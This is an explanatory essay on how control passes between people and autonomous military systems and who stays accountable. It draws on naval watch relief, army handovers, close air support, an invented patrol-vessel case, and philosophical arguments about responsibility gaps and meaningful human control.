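# Transferring Control Between Humans and Autonomous Military Systems: Who Is Accountable

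## What is handed over and what accountability requires

Many armed forces operate aircraft, vessels, vehicles and weapons that can do part of their work without a person directing them. How much the person directs can change during a mission. A pilot on the ground may steer a drone by hand, leave it to fly a search pattern, then steer it again when something appears. Each change is a transfer of control. When the system carries weapons, a transfer raises the question of who is accountable if something goes wrong, which armies have long had to settle when control passes between people.

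The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that the constraints on where forces may use these weapons, and against which targets, are loosening.

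Control authority means the right and the technical ability to direct a given function of a system at a given moment. A transfer is any passing of control authority, in either direction. A handover is a transfer from a human to a machine, or between two people during a change of watch. A takeover is a transfer from a machine to a human. In a partial transfer, some functions pass and others do not. Whoever has the right to direct a function usually also has the ability, and much of the trouble arises when this is not the case. For example, an operator whose radio link has failed still has the right to stop a drone but no longer the ability.

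### Command, control and who answers

Soldiers distinguish command from control, though they nearly always say the two words together. *Command* (2024), the Australian Defence Force's main text for teaching the subject to officers, defines command as the lawful authority a commander has over subordinates by rank or assignment. Control is a narrower authority over part of what a subordinate organisation does, and a commander exercises it by giving direction, taking in feedback and keeping information moving. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a distinction between leading and executing. On that basis, they propose that humans set the purpose and limits for military robots, and the robots work out the details. This approach would replace meaningful human control, the contested standard that humans must understand and influence a weapon enough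 to answer for what it does.

A transfer gives a machine control of certain functions, but not command. The Australian Defence Force gives command to an individual and says that command depends on "actions only human beings can perform, despite the advance of technology".

The same doctrine distinguishes authority, responsibility and accountability. Authority is the right and power to judge, act or command. Responsibility is an expectation that a person will do a duty to an accepted standard. Accountability is "the acceptance of the outcomes of action or inaction", which in practice means having to explain an act and bear its consequences. A commander can delegate authority, so that a subordinate decides and acts in the commander's name, but remains accountable for the mission. Commanders answer for what happens while they are in command "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution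 or fault". The doctrine gives the example of a 2017 raid in Yemen, in which US forces lost a serviceman and an aircraft and caused between four and twelve civilian casualties. The head of US Central Command, which directs US forces across the region, accepted responsibility for the raid in public testimony.

Someone is always accountable in this sense, but that person does not necessarily deserve punishment. Under the Australian criminal code, as the doctrine summarises it, a commander is liable for a subordinate's breach of the law of war only if the commander knew of the breach or was reckless about it, and then failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or report it. Under the doctrine, people can be held responsible at all only if they had the power and ability to do what others expected.

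Transfers to machines make that precondition harder to meet. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) quotes the principles that states affirmed in 2019 in the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN forum on autonomous weapons. One of them is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. People therefore remain accountable after a function is handed to a machine, even though some of them may have lost the power and ability that went with it.

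Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of a machine, so a chain of responsibility always exists. That seems right, but when the chain includes a dozen people, it doesn't settle which of them should explain why the machine mistook one boat for another, or whether any of them could have foreseen the mistake. If none could, the result may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly bear responsibility.

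### The functions

Control of a weapon is handed over function by function. NATO's procedure for targets that turn up too late for ordinary planning has seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Diplomats have used shorter lists, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces how these have changed. In 2014 the ICRC listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking. A year later it included detecting, identifying and tracking under "select". The UN group's working text of June 2026 uses "identify, select, and engage". The choice of verbs matters because most definitions of an autonomous weapon, including the one in US Directive 3000.09, depend on which functions the machine performs without a human.

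For tracing accountability a finer list is more useful, because people and machines can divide the work at any of these points:

- Detect: pick an object out of the background.
- Identify: establish what it is, and whether it belongs to a class that forces may lawfully attack.
- Track: keep hold of the same object as it moves.
- Select: choose this object over other candidates.
- Decide: commit to attacking it.
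- Release: apply the force, for example by launching a missile. This is the force function.
- Abort: call off or divert the attack while there is still time.
- Assess: judge what the attack did.

Existing weapons divide tasks between human and machine in different ways. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since 1980, searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the result with no operator input during the engagement. The Israeli Harpy is a munition that circles over an area looking for radars. It compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence systems and dives on a match, but aborts the attack by itself if the radar goes silent before impact. With the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets through a camera, the pilot picks a type of target and assigns one to each bomb. The manufacturer lets the customer's own rules determine whether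 a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another, so the division between human and machine depends partly on the customer's policy.

Even a single function can be shared between people and a weapon. Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. When a crew launches a Harpy, people have already classified the target in law by deciding that hostile air-defence radars count as targets. The other tasks fall wholly or partly to the munition. On Sari's reading, the duty also continues up to the attack itself, so the crew cannot fully discharge it at launch.

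People can also shape an attack without holding any function while it happens. Boulanin and colleagues point out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target or the time and place of the strike. They therefore recommend limits on the weapon's task, target types, area and running time, control over the surroundings (such as keeping civilians out), and arrangements for a person to supervise and step in. Somebody draws the boundary of the patrol area days before anything enters it. This is an inherited decision, meaning one that a person or machine made before a transfer and that still affects what happens after it.

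### How a transfer comes about

A transfer can be whole or partial, planned or forced, and either side can start it. Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional mission that includes most of these kinds of transfer. A commander has a badly wounded soldier, and enemy air defences rule out evacuation by air. The commander assigns the evacuation to an uncrewed ground vehicle, chooses one of the three routes it proposes, and leaves the driving to it. This handover is planned and partial, and a human starts it. The commander also requires the vehicle to report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and to send a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

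Dust on the track slows the vehicle by 2 to 3 per cent, so it carries on and sends a note. Then a fallen tree requires a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to refer the decision back to the commander, which would be a takeover started by the machine, but it is in a radio dead zone and the message does not get through. The vehicle's software falls back on the commander's stated purpose and takes the detour. Control authority over the route has now moved because of a choice that whoever designed the fallback made before that day. When the vehicle is partway round, the commander receives the message and replies that the detour is approved.

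The paper presents this as mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. That may be good enough for a detour, but the approval did not decide the route, because the vehicle was already on it. If the vehicle had launched a missile instead of taking a detour, the same log would record a human approving an attack that had already happened. Such a case is plausible, since the Australian Defence Force instructs commanders to assume that the enemy or the environment will disrupt communications.

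### Two opposite ways to transfer only the force function

People sometimes speak of releasing "only the force function", and the phrase can describe two arrangements that have almost nothing in common.

In one type of handover, humans find, identify and select the target and decide to attack it, and the machine carries out the attack. Examples are a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates and a radar-homing missile that a crew fires at one known radar. The humans know what they are attacking and why. But unless they have kept the ability to abort, they may lose the chance to react if something changes between the decision and the impact, such as an ambulance pulling up beside the target.

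In the other case, the machine detects, identifies, tracks and selects the target, and the human decides only whether to fire. Sari notes that some automated targeting tools may reduce the operator's decision to confirmation. The weapon will not fire without this person, who formally controls the attack. But the person did none of the preceding work and may know only what the machine displays about the target.

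The usual definitions do little to distinguish a missile with fixed coordinates from a weapon whose operator controls only the trigger. The UN working text leaves out any system for which personnel determine the specific target, so it excludes the missile. The ICRC does not count a decision-support system that feeds a weapon as an autonomous weapon if a human makes the decision. That appears to exclude the second arrangement too, although the operator may have only a minute to decide and a coloured box on a screen to go by.

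### An invented example: the patrol vessel

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed vessel armed with small guided missiles patrols the approach to a naval anchorage. Its standing orders allow it to detect, identify, track and select targets by itself, but it needs permission from an operator on shore to fire. It has tracked a boat for forty minutes when it sends a request for that permission. The operator, B, came on shift two minutes earlier.

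| Minute | What happens | The vessel holds | A person holds | What the person on watch has seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Operator A switches on patrol mode | Detect, identify, track, select | A: decide, release, abort, assess | The patrol area and the standing orders |
| 0 | The radar picks up a boat | Same | Same | One dot among eleven |
| 12 | The vessel drops the explanation "fishing boat": too fast | Same | Same | Nothing; the entry goes to a log |
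| 26 | The vessel drops "boat in distress, radio dead": the boat turned towards the anchorage after two unanswered calls | Same | Same | Nothing; the entry goes to a log |
| 31 | The vessel classifies the boat as hostile and selects it | Same | Same | The dot turns red |
| 38 | Operator B relieves Operator A | Same | B: decide, release, abort, assess | The red dot, and a remark from A that the vessel is tracking it |
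| 40 | The vessel asks for permission to fire, with ninety seconds to answer | Same | Same | A camera image, the word "hostile" and a countdown |
| 41 | B grants permission; the vessel may fire once it has a clear shot | Detect, identify, track, select, release | B: abort, assess (decide is spent) | The same image |
| 42 | A missile hits the boat after twenty seconds in flight | Detect, track | B: assess | Smoke |

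After the patrol begins, control authority moves only twice. At minute 38 it passes from one person to another. At minute 41 B decides to fire and hands the shot over to the vessel. Formally, this is an arrangement in which the human decides and the machine delivers the force. In practice, B's role was much closer to just pulling the trigger, because the vessel had identified and selected the boat before B sat down. Both descriptions fit, so in a dispute each party would use the one that favored it.

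B also inherited the vessel's decisions to drop two explanations and to settle on "hostile". The weakest was the decision at minute 26 to rule out distress. A boat with a dead radio does not answer calls, and a boat in distress might well turn towards an anchorage. B could have seen this weakness in a few seconds, but only if B knew that the vessel had considered distress and ruled it out.

Suppose the boat did have a dead radio and was running for shelter. Investigators would want to know who held each function, minute by minute. The table lists the vessel as responsible for identification, but a vessel cannot be held accountable, so they would look for the people behind it. Somebody wrote the rule that a turn towards the anchorage excludes distress, and somebody approved it. Operator A switched on patrol mode with that rule in force. Under the Australian principle, their commander answers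 for the watch, whatever he or she knew about it.

To establish what each person knew, investigators would have to distinguish between what the log contained, what the screen displayed and what anybody read. From minute 26, the log contained the reason for excluding distress. A had twelve minutes to open it but no prompt to do so, while B had only ninety seconds, with a countdown running.

They would also ask what each person could still change. Until minute 38, A could have ordered another call or a closer look, and would have lost almost nothing by doing so. B could refuse the request or let it lapse, and after the launch had about twenty seconds to divert the missile, but learned nothing new in that time that gave a reason to divert it. The people who wrote the rule could have changed it at any time before the patrol, but not at minute 40.

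Most of this depends on what people or systems recorded. The Australian Defence Force wants written records even when commanders talk face to face, because people forget or misremember what they told each other. A's remark at minute 38 may survive only as two conflicting recollections. The vessel's log may contain its conclusions but not the explanations it discarded, or contain both but not the image displayed to B. If the only remaining record is "hostile, permission granted, minute 41", the investigators can establish little more than that B said yes.

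## How armed forces hand over control between people

Armed forces passed control from one person to another long before they had machines that could take it. A sailor relieves another on watch, one battalion replaces another in the line, and a pilot gives the controls to a co-pilot. Procedures set in advance when responsibility passes and what the person taking over must know by then. Procedures for transfers to or from a machine have to settle the same points. But what crews do can differ from what the procedures require. In 2017, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain had watch rules and still lost track of which console was steering the ship.

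### Relieving a naval watch

The U.S. Navy (2012) describes the relief of a watch step by step in its Standard Organization and Regulations Manual, of which there is now a later U.S. Navy (2017) edition. A watch normally lasts four hours, so the clock starts most reliefs. The new watch arrives half an hour before the hour, its members relieve their counterparts fifteen minutes later, and the supervisors relieve on the hour. The sequence for each person is firm:

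1. The newcomer inspects the equipment and reads the log back to their own last watch. The two discuss anything odd and resolve unusual readings.
2. With the supervisor's permission, the newcomer reports "Ready to relieve."
3. The person on watch gives a status report, and the newcomer tours the station.
4. The person on watch finishes the briefing, including orders not yet carried out and events about to happen, and answers questions.
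5. Once fully satisfied, the newcomer says "I relieve you." Responsibility shifts at that moment.
6. The other person answers "I stand relieved."
7. The newcomer reports the relief to the supervisor, and the outgoing person completes and signs the log before leaving.

The person handing over and the person taking over must both make sure that the latter knows about every unusual condition, including the tactical situation and any sailors working up a mast. The Navy also forbids two key people in the same area from handing over at the same time, because it expects a crew to handle breakdowns and tactical decisions less well during a relief.

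A person taking over the watch who finds something seriously wrong must decline it until the commanding officer or another competent authority has given guidance. The Navy prints this rule in capitals, which it reserves for orders that carry penalties under military law. The person already on watch remains responsible in the meantime, so someone is always accountable for the post. South African civil rules, published with the *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, also forbid the outgoing officer to hand the watch to someone who is obviously incapable. The outgoing officer must finish any important operation already under way unless the master or chief engineer orders otherwise.

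The Navy is just as strict about records. Nobody may erase an entry in the deck log. If the commanding officer orders a change that the log keeper believes is wrong, the log keeper need not make it, and the commanding officer must enter the remark over his or her own signature. The log and a separate book of engine orders must also show when the bridge takes direct control of the engines and when it gives that control up. The Navy therefore records this partial transfer even when control of the ship's steering and weapons stays where it was.

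In the invented case of the patrol vessel, operator B came on shift at minute 38 and received a request to fire at minute 40. Under the Navy's timetable for supervisors, B would have arrived at about minute 8, before the vessel had ruled out either innocent explanation for the boat. B would have had to read the log, and A would have had to explain why the dot was red, not just say that the vessel was tracking the boat. Under the South African rule, A might well have kept the watch until the encounter was over.

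### One army unit replaces another

Army units hand over whole areas of ground to each other, sometimes with an enemy close enough to interfere. The U.S. Army's *Tactics* (2023) describes two such operations. In a relief in place, a new unit replaces another and takes over its mission and area. In a passage of lines, one force moves through another's positions, forwards to attack or backwards out of contact with the enemy. Commanders normally draw a battle handover line in front of the stationary force, near enough for that force to cover it with direct fire. Control of the fight beyond the line passes from one force to the other.

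A higher headquarters orders the operation. The two units then put their command posts together if they can, and exchange plans, intelligence, and the locations of friendly troops and obstacles such as minefields. In a passage of lines, the intelligence must include both known and suspected enemy locations, with a focus on the previous 72 hours. In a relief, the incoming unit adopts the outgoing unit's plan for artillery fire. Gun crews also exchange range cards, which are sketches of what a weapon can hit from its position.

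The incoming troops therefore inherit many decisions that other people made, including where shells would fall and mines would be laid. The Army requires the incoming troops to verify the obstacle records. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025), written for medics in the Army's Ranger units, requires the outgoing team to pass on everything it has learned, but the incoming team remains responsible for confirming it.

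Soldiers arrive and leave an area in stages, so the Army ties the change of command to a threshold. In a relief, command usually passes when the incoming commander has good enough communications to control the operation and about two-thirds of the people securing the area are in place. In a passage of lines, it usually passes when about two-thirds of the moving force has gone through. If the enemy attacks during a relief before command has passed, the outgoing commander controls every unit in the area, including the newcomers, unless the orders specify otherwise. Some soldiers may then have to fight under a commander who is not their own, but they know who is in charge. The Army acknowledges that in a passage of lines, two chains of command working in one area may cause confusion.

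A commander can also gain authority over fire without gaining command of the guns. In a forward passage, the commander who has moved through controls fire beyond the handover line, but until the passage is complete may still have only the stationary force's artillery to use, which remains under the stationary commander.

In its chapters on these operations, the U.S. Army gives the incoming commander no explicit right to refuse command and doesn't require a log entry at the moment of transfer. In a relief, the two commanders together choose the time or event at which command passes, so the incoming commander has some say. After the transfer, the incoming commander must inform every unit involved.

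### Flight controls and ground stations

Two pilots in one cockpit usually pass the controls with three phrases. The pilot who is flying says "you have the flight controls". The other takes hold and answers "I have the flight controls". The first pilot then repeats "you have the flight controls" and lets go, often after looking across to check. If the second pilot doesn't answer, the first keeps flying. The exchange takes a few seconds and needs little briefing, since both pilots have been watching the same instruments. The pilot in command keeps overall accountability for the flight throughout, whoever is flying.

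An uncrewed aircraft can change crews in flight. One crew near the runway may handle the take-off, and another in a different country may then fly the mission. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, summarise the work of a NATO group with members from seven countries. They list transfer of control, connectivity, and keeping what people know and do consistent among the human problems that became prominent as forces linked more vehicles and stations. Consistency matters because the controls at the new station may not match the state of the aircraft. A Predator B crashed in Arizona in 2006 after its pilot moved to a second console where a lever was in the fuel cut-off position.

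Acknowledgements are also less reliable at a distance. Suppose the first crew sends an offer of control over a data link and gets no reply. The second crew may never have received the offer, or its acceptance may have been lost. If the first crew keeps flying the aircraft, both crews may believe they have control, and if it stops, perhaps neither will. Repeating the exchange makes this confusion less likely but cannot rule it out, since the last message can always fail to arrive. Designers therefore need a rule for which station's commands the aircraft will obey, and the aircraft needs a way to show both crews which station that is.

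If a co-pilot doesn't respond, one pilot is still flying the aircraft. But Draper and colleagues point out that if the link to an uncrewed aircraft fails, the operator can neither notice an unexpected event nor react to it. The aircraft then has only its built-in fallback, like the ground vehicle in the radio dead zone.

### Clearing someone else to fire

People also hand over authority over weapons separately from other authority. On a US warship, the tactical action officer works in the combat information centre, where the crew tracks nearby ships and aircraft, and directs the weapons if the commanding officer has authorised it. The officer of the deck remains in charge of the ship and its safety. If the commanding officer has authorised it, the tactical action officer may also direct the officer of the deck to manoeuvre the ship for combat. If the officer of the deck thinks the manoeuvre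 would put the ship in immediate danger, he or she must decline and tell the commanding officer at once.

The U.S. Navy requires the officer of the deck to refuse direction from the person in charge of the ship's weapons when following it would endanger the ship. The rule doesn't require the officer to judge whether the target is the right one.

Close air support comes nearer to a transfer of the force function alone. Aircraft attack an enemy near friendly troops, and a controller, usually on the ground with those troops, shares the work with a pilot overhead. In American practice, the controller gives the pilot a standard nine-item briefing that includes the target's description, location and elevation, and the position of the nearest friendly troops. The pilot reads back the items that would do the most harm if they were wrong, such as the location and elevation. The two then confirm that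 they are looking at the same target. When the pilot reports starting the attack run, the controller says "cleared hot", which permits the pilot to release the weapon. Either can call off the attack.

The phrase gives permission to release a weapon, but it doesn't put the controller in charge of the aircraft or oblige the pilot to fire. What each person answers for follows from this division:

- The ground commander answers for the decision to use force there, with those troops and civilians nearby, and gives the controller the authority to clear attacks.
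- The controller answers for describing the target correctly and for clearing the attack only when the conditions for it hold.
- The pilot answers for flying the aircraft and aiming at the target described, and for holding fire if what is in view doesn't match the description.

A controller can also give a broader permission, "cleared to engage", which covers several attacks within stated limits and leaves the timing to the pilot. By the second or third attack, the pilot is acting on a decision the controller made earlier. The arrangement therefore requires the pilot to keep looking and the controller to remain able to call off the attack.

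On the patrol vessel, B seems to be in the controller's position and the vessel in the pilot's. A controller normally tells the pilot what the target is, and so can catch a mistake in the read-back. But here the vessel identified the target to B, so B did not already know the correct answer to check against. The people who designed the vessel's procedure should not treat B's clearance as equivalent to a controller's.

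### The procedures side by side

The entries for the naval watch and the army units follow the two American manuals. The other three describe common practice, which varies between services and aircraft.

| Procedure | What starts it | What must pass | When responsibility moves | May the receiver refuse? | What is on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief of a naval watch | Usually the clock | Equipment state, tactical situation, outstanding orders, anything unusual | On the words "I relieve you" | Yes, and must if the situation justifies it | A log that the outgoing sailor signs |
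| Battle handover and relief between army units | An order from a higher headquarters | Plans, intelligence, arrangements for fire, obstacle locations | At a set time or event, often at about two-thirds of the force | No stated right, though the two commanders often settle the moment together | Orders and exchanged plans; no set entry for the moment itself |
| Exchange of flight controls | A request by either pilot | Who is flying, and anything the other pilot can't see | Control moves on "I have the flight controls"; the pilot in command answers throughout | Yes, by not accepting | The voice recorder, if the aircraft has one |
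| Uncrewed aircraft between ground stations | The end of the launch phase, a crew change or a faulty console | The aircraft's state, the control settings and the state of the link | When the receiving crew confirms that it has control | Usually, as long as the first station can still fly the aircraft | Data from the stations, depending on the system |
| Clearance in close air support | A need for fire near friendly troops | The target, its location and elevation, friendly positions, restrictions | Permission passes on "cleared hot"; each person keeps his or her own duties | Yes, the pilot may hold fire | Radio and video recordings, if the crew or controller makes them |

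### When one party is a machine

A machine can perform some of these steps almost unchanged. Software can request permission, report its status, repeat an acknowledgement and log the time, and it can do so consistently without getting tired. The Navy's rules for records are also worth copying. If an electronic logger for engine orders breaks down, the crew must keep the log by hand, so the record continues. A machine's log would also need protection against later changes, because software has no conscience to stop it from entering a false correction.

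The time to prepare is harder to preserve when a machine hands over control. A sailor taking over a watch has half an hour to read, inspect and ask questions. A machine often hands over control because it has encountered something it can't handle, and its operator may have a minute or less. Refusing control then does little good, because it leaves the function with a machine that has just reported trouble. Refusal works among sailors because somebody competent still has the watch. A machine would provide the same protection only if it could sustain a safe holding action, such as keeping its distance from the boat, while the operator prepares.

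The Navy's ban on simultaneous reliefs suggests another safeguard. Commanders could bar machines from passing decisions to an operator who has just come on shift, and keep the outgoing operator at the console until the new one is ready. On the patrol vessel, A would then have received the request at minute 40, but this would have helped only if something had also prompted A to open the log.

A machine can refuse control only if its designers gave it a test that it can fail. It might check its battery, sensors and link, and reject the handover if one of them is faulty. Draper and colleagues call automation brittle because designers usually fix its decision rules early, and those rules can't resolve circumstances that nobody foresaw. When a machine reports that it is ready, it has therefore passed the checks its designers chose. A sailor who says "Ready to relieve" has also had the chance to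 notice things that no checklist included. Sailors sometimes say it without looking, but the Navy can punish them for that.

The step "I relieve you" doesn't carry over to handovers from a person to a machine, because a machine can transmit the words but can't be held accountable for them. An operator who hands a function to a machine is in much the same position as an officer of the deck who switches on an autopilot and is still on watch, but has less to do. The procedure should therefore name, at the time of the transfer, the person who stays accountable for each function the machine holds. The Army does something similar halfway through a relief, when one commander controls everyone in the area, regardless of their unit.

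A clearance to fire raises a further difficulty when the link is unreliable. In an example from Draper and colleagues, an uncrewed aircraft must be able to complete its mission despite jamming, but may use force only if a human operator authorises it. If the mission is an attack and jamming blocks the authorisation, the aircraft can't meet both requirements unless somebody cleared the attack in advance. A pilot with advance clearance can still hold fire if an ambulance appears beside the target, but an uncrewed aircraft will do so only if its designers enabled it to recognise the ambulance and treat it as a reason not to fire.

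## Arguments about who is responsible after a partial transfer

A procedure can name someone to answer for every function, but that doesn't make it fair to blame them. Philosophers have argued for two decades about who, if anyone, deserves blame when an autonomous machine does harm. Most of them were considering machines that run without people. After a partial transfer, a person still holds some control, but that doesn't necessarily make them responsible for the harm.

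*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) describes a weapon that finds tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can reliably tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Nobody approves the individual shot in Wood's version. Suppose instead that the weapon selects a vehicle, an officer looks at the screen for a minute and approves, and the missile kills a bulldozer driver.

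### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. People have traditionally held the manufacturer or the operator responsible for what a machine does. Matthias argued that this practice breaks down for machines that learn:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and they lack that control if they can't predict its behaviour.
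2. The manufacturer and operator of a machine that learns and acts by itself can't, in principle, predict its behaviour.
3. So it isn't fair to hold either of them responsible.
4. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option.
5. Society therefore faces a gap, which Matthias thought no traditional way of assigning responsibility could bridge.

A driver whose brakes fail without warning has a similar excuse, but a learning machine changes its behaviour even when it is working properly.

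Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the worry to weapons and went further, concluding that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because no one could justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He started from the premise that people may fight a war only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. He ruled out the programmers because they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and because a machine that learns will in time do things they neither intended nor foresaw. The commander sent the weapon out but did not choose the target, and Sparrow argued that the more freely the machine chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander. He ruled out the machine because it can't suffer and so can't be punished.

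Armed forces can avoid much of Matthias's second premise by freezing the software before they deploy it, and Wood's case for autonomous weapons excludes any that learn in the field. Frozen software can still surprise people. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, point out that testers have got image-recognition systems to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. But a commander who knows that such mistakes happen can be to blame for running the risk, even without foreseeing the particular mistake. Sparrow's commander looks much less innocent if they read in the manual that the weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers and then sent it to a building site. The remaining responsibility gap is limited to harm that everyone involved had good reason to think unlikely.

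Requiring a person to approve each shot may not close the remaining gap in responsibility. An officer who approves a shot at a tank that isn't there has chosen to fire, but not at what the shot actually hits.

### Following the harm back to people

Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss two philosophers who think that commanders can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander will deploy one only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. A commander who deploys it anywhere else is responsible for the damage. Johannes Himmelreich accepts that commanders often control only the probability of a result, and offers a test for when that is enough. A person controls whether an outcome happens if there is an order the person can give such that:

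- if the person gave it, the outcome would happen in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if the person didn't give it, the outcome would not happen.

The officer passes this test for the destruction of that vehicle, because the officer's answer determines whether the missile launches. But the officer fails it for the outcome "the missile hits an enemy tank" if tanks and bulldozers look alike on the screen, because the same yes could then hit either one. So whether the officer had control depends on how one describes what happened, and the officer lacked control under the description that matters most.

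Amoroso and Tamburrini object that commanders often fail the test too. To pass it, they must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they had in mind when they gave the order. The newer version of the Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, can circle for up to nine hours, and in that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school or a hospital. The commander can then plead ignorance. Programmers and engineers can plead that they played a small part in a complex system, and the weapon's reviewers can plead that no test covers every battlefield, so nobody is to blame if all these pleas succeed.

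These arguments probably won't all succeed. Even if nobody could test the weapon for a certain kind of place, somebody still chose to send it there. But the blame may fall on a procurement official who made a slightly careless decision three years earlier, and that blame may be very small compared with the harm.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the harm to the people it affected, nobody who can explain it to public institutions, or nobody who felt responsible for preventing it. After a partial transfer, some of these gaps can occur without the others. The officer can explain the approval to a board of inquiry but not why the weapon classified the bulldozer as a tank. An engineer may be able to explain the classification without being at fault for it.

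### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to work out what kind of control would prevent a gap. They built on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an act if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For machines, this becomes two conditions:

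- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is always possible to follow what the system did back to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, with a proper moral understanding of it.

The relevant reasons include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains tracking as the degree to which a system's behaviour varies with the reasons and aims of the people in control. This doesn't require anyone to be operating the controls. A person can also take part in every attack while the system tracks very little. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) points out that an operator who is merely "in the kill chain" may lean towards one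 answer because of how the information looks on the screen.

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, since they can't follow the reasoning that the law of war requires or adjust to everything that matters in their surroundings. Wood replies that this requires too much of a machine. Suppose a thermostat that has learned to keep its owner comfortable cools the office because the owner is wearing a thick sweater, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The owner controlled the thermostat even though it tracked no moral reasons, and forgot about the colleague.

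The example does show that people can be to blame for what a machine does even when the machine doesn't track moral reasons. But much of the disagreement disappears if the condition applies to the people and the machine together. The anti-tank weapon can't tell tanks from bulldozers on its own, so a commander who keeps it away from farms and building sites makes the commander and weapon together respond to that difference.

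The tracking and tracing conditions give different results for the two arrangements that people call transferring only the force function. When people find and choose the target and the machine only delivers the force, tracing leads directly to the people who chose the target. Tracking is good at launch but gets worse every minute until impact, unless someone can still abort.

How precisely people must choose the target is less clear. Some missiles fired together divide up a group of targets so that no two hit the same one. Amoroso and Tamburrini still attribute every hit to the person who launched them, because the order was specific, such as to destroy a particular line of tanks. They judge the British Brimstone missile differently when it searches a "kill box", an area the operator marked. The operator believes the box contains valid targets but has not picked one, so one of the decisions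 leading to the attack is missing. An earlier Brimstone worked only in this mode. The Royal Air Force found it incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan and asked for a modification that let people pick the target with a laser.

When the machine selects the target and an officer only approves release, the system appears to meet the tracking condition, because it fires only with the officer's consent. If the officer had known that the vehicle was a bulldozer, the officer would have refused and the weapon would not have fired. But the system followed a decision that the officer had to make without knowing what the vehicle was.

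The tracing condition is hard to apply for a different reason. The officer understood what it means to kill someone but not how the weapon identifies tanks, while the engineers understood the identification but had never heard of this field. The system meets the condition if their combined understanding is enough, but not if one person must understand both. The stricter reading seems closer to the condition's purpose, because neither the officer nor the engineers were in a position to notice the mistake. The engineers could have helped by sharing what they knew, for example through an on-screen notice that the sensors can't rule out a bulldozer.

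### Who is responsible when a person only approves release

The officer is the obvious person to hold responsible, because nothing would have happened without the approval and the officer was free to refuse. Holding the officer responsible also gives armed forces a definite person to name and gives officers a reason to look carefully. But many other people's actions were also necessary, including those of whoever loaded the missile. The officer is supposed to differ from the loader by exercising judgement, and a minute at a screen may not be enough time to do that.

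Wood calls a system "will-offloading" when people defer to its recommendations instead of deciding, and argues that someone who only defers has stopped acting as a moral agent. People are likely to defer because they see the recommendation before they have formed their own view. A commander could station an officer at such a system mainly to absorb the blame, which is known as using a person as a moral crumple zone.

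An officer who doesn't know what a vehicle is can still refuse approval. If refusing would only have let a possible tank drive away, approving in ignorance was a bad choice and the officer is to blame for it. If the vehicle seemed about to fire on soldiers nearby, refusing was dangerous too, and the officer has a much better excuse. How much the officer is to blame therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it would have been to refuse.

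Others would blame the people who built, tested and configured the classifier, because the mistake was to classify a bulldozer as a tank. They had months to think and knew far more about the classifier's weaknesses than the officer did. But they assessed a kind of radar and engine signature, not this particular vehicle, and may have warned in writing against using the weapon near heavy machinery. They can also say that they relied on an officer to check each target, which is a fair defence if the check could have caught the error, but a poor one if they designed the check themselves and gave the officer a minute and a picture in which bulldozers look like tanks. Blaming only the designers would also leave officers with little reason to reject any target.

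Most people would probably say that both parties to a partial transfer share responsibility, but shares of responsibility don't normally have to add up to a fixed total. If two people push an occupied car off a cliff, each is guilty of the killing, and a third person pushing would not reduce anyone's guilt. If the total were fixed, each new reviewer or approver would make everyone else less guilty, and an army could reduce each person's responsibility by requiring more signatures.

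It makes more sense to divide responsibility by decision. The officer is fully responsible for giving approval on the evidence available, the designers for the classifier and the check they offered, and the commander for using the weapon where bulldozers were at work. Controllers and pilots in close air support already divide their duties in roughly this way. The objection is that all of these decisions might have been reasonable, which would leave a driver dead and nobody to blame. That can happen with any weapon, but it is harder to accept here because the people who divided the work could have divided it so that somebody was able to recognise a bulldozer.

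### What an approver must know

An officer who approves a machine's choice of target becomes responsible for it only if they were in a position to reject it. One test is to ask what the officer would have done if the machine had been wrong. If the screen would have looked the same for a tank and a bulldozer, and the officer would have given the same answer for both, the approval only delayed the machine's choice.

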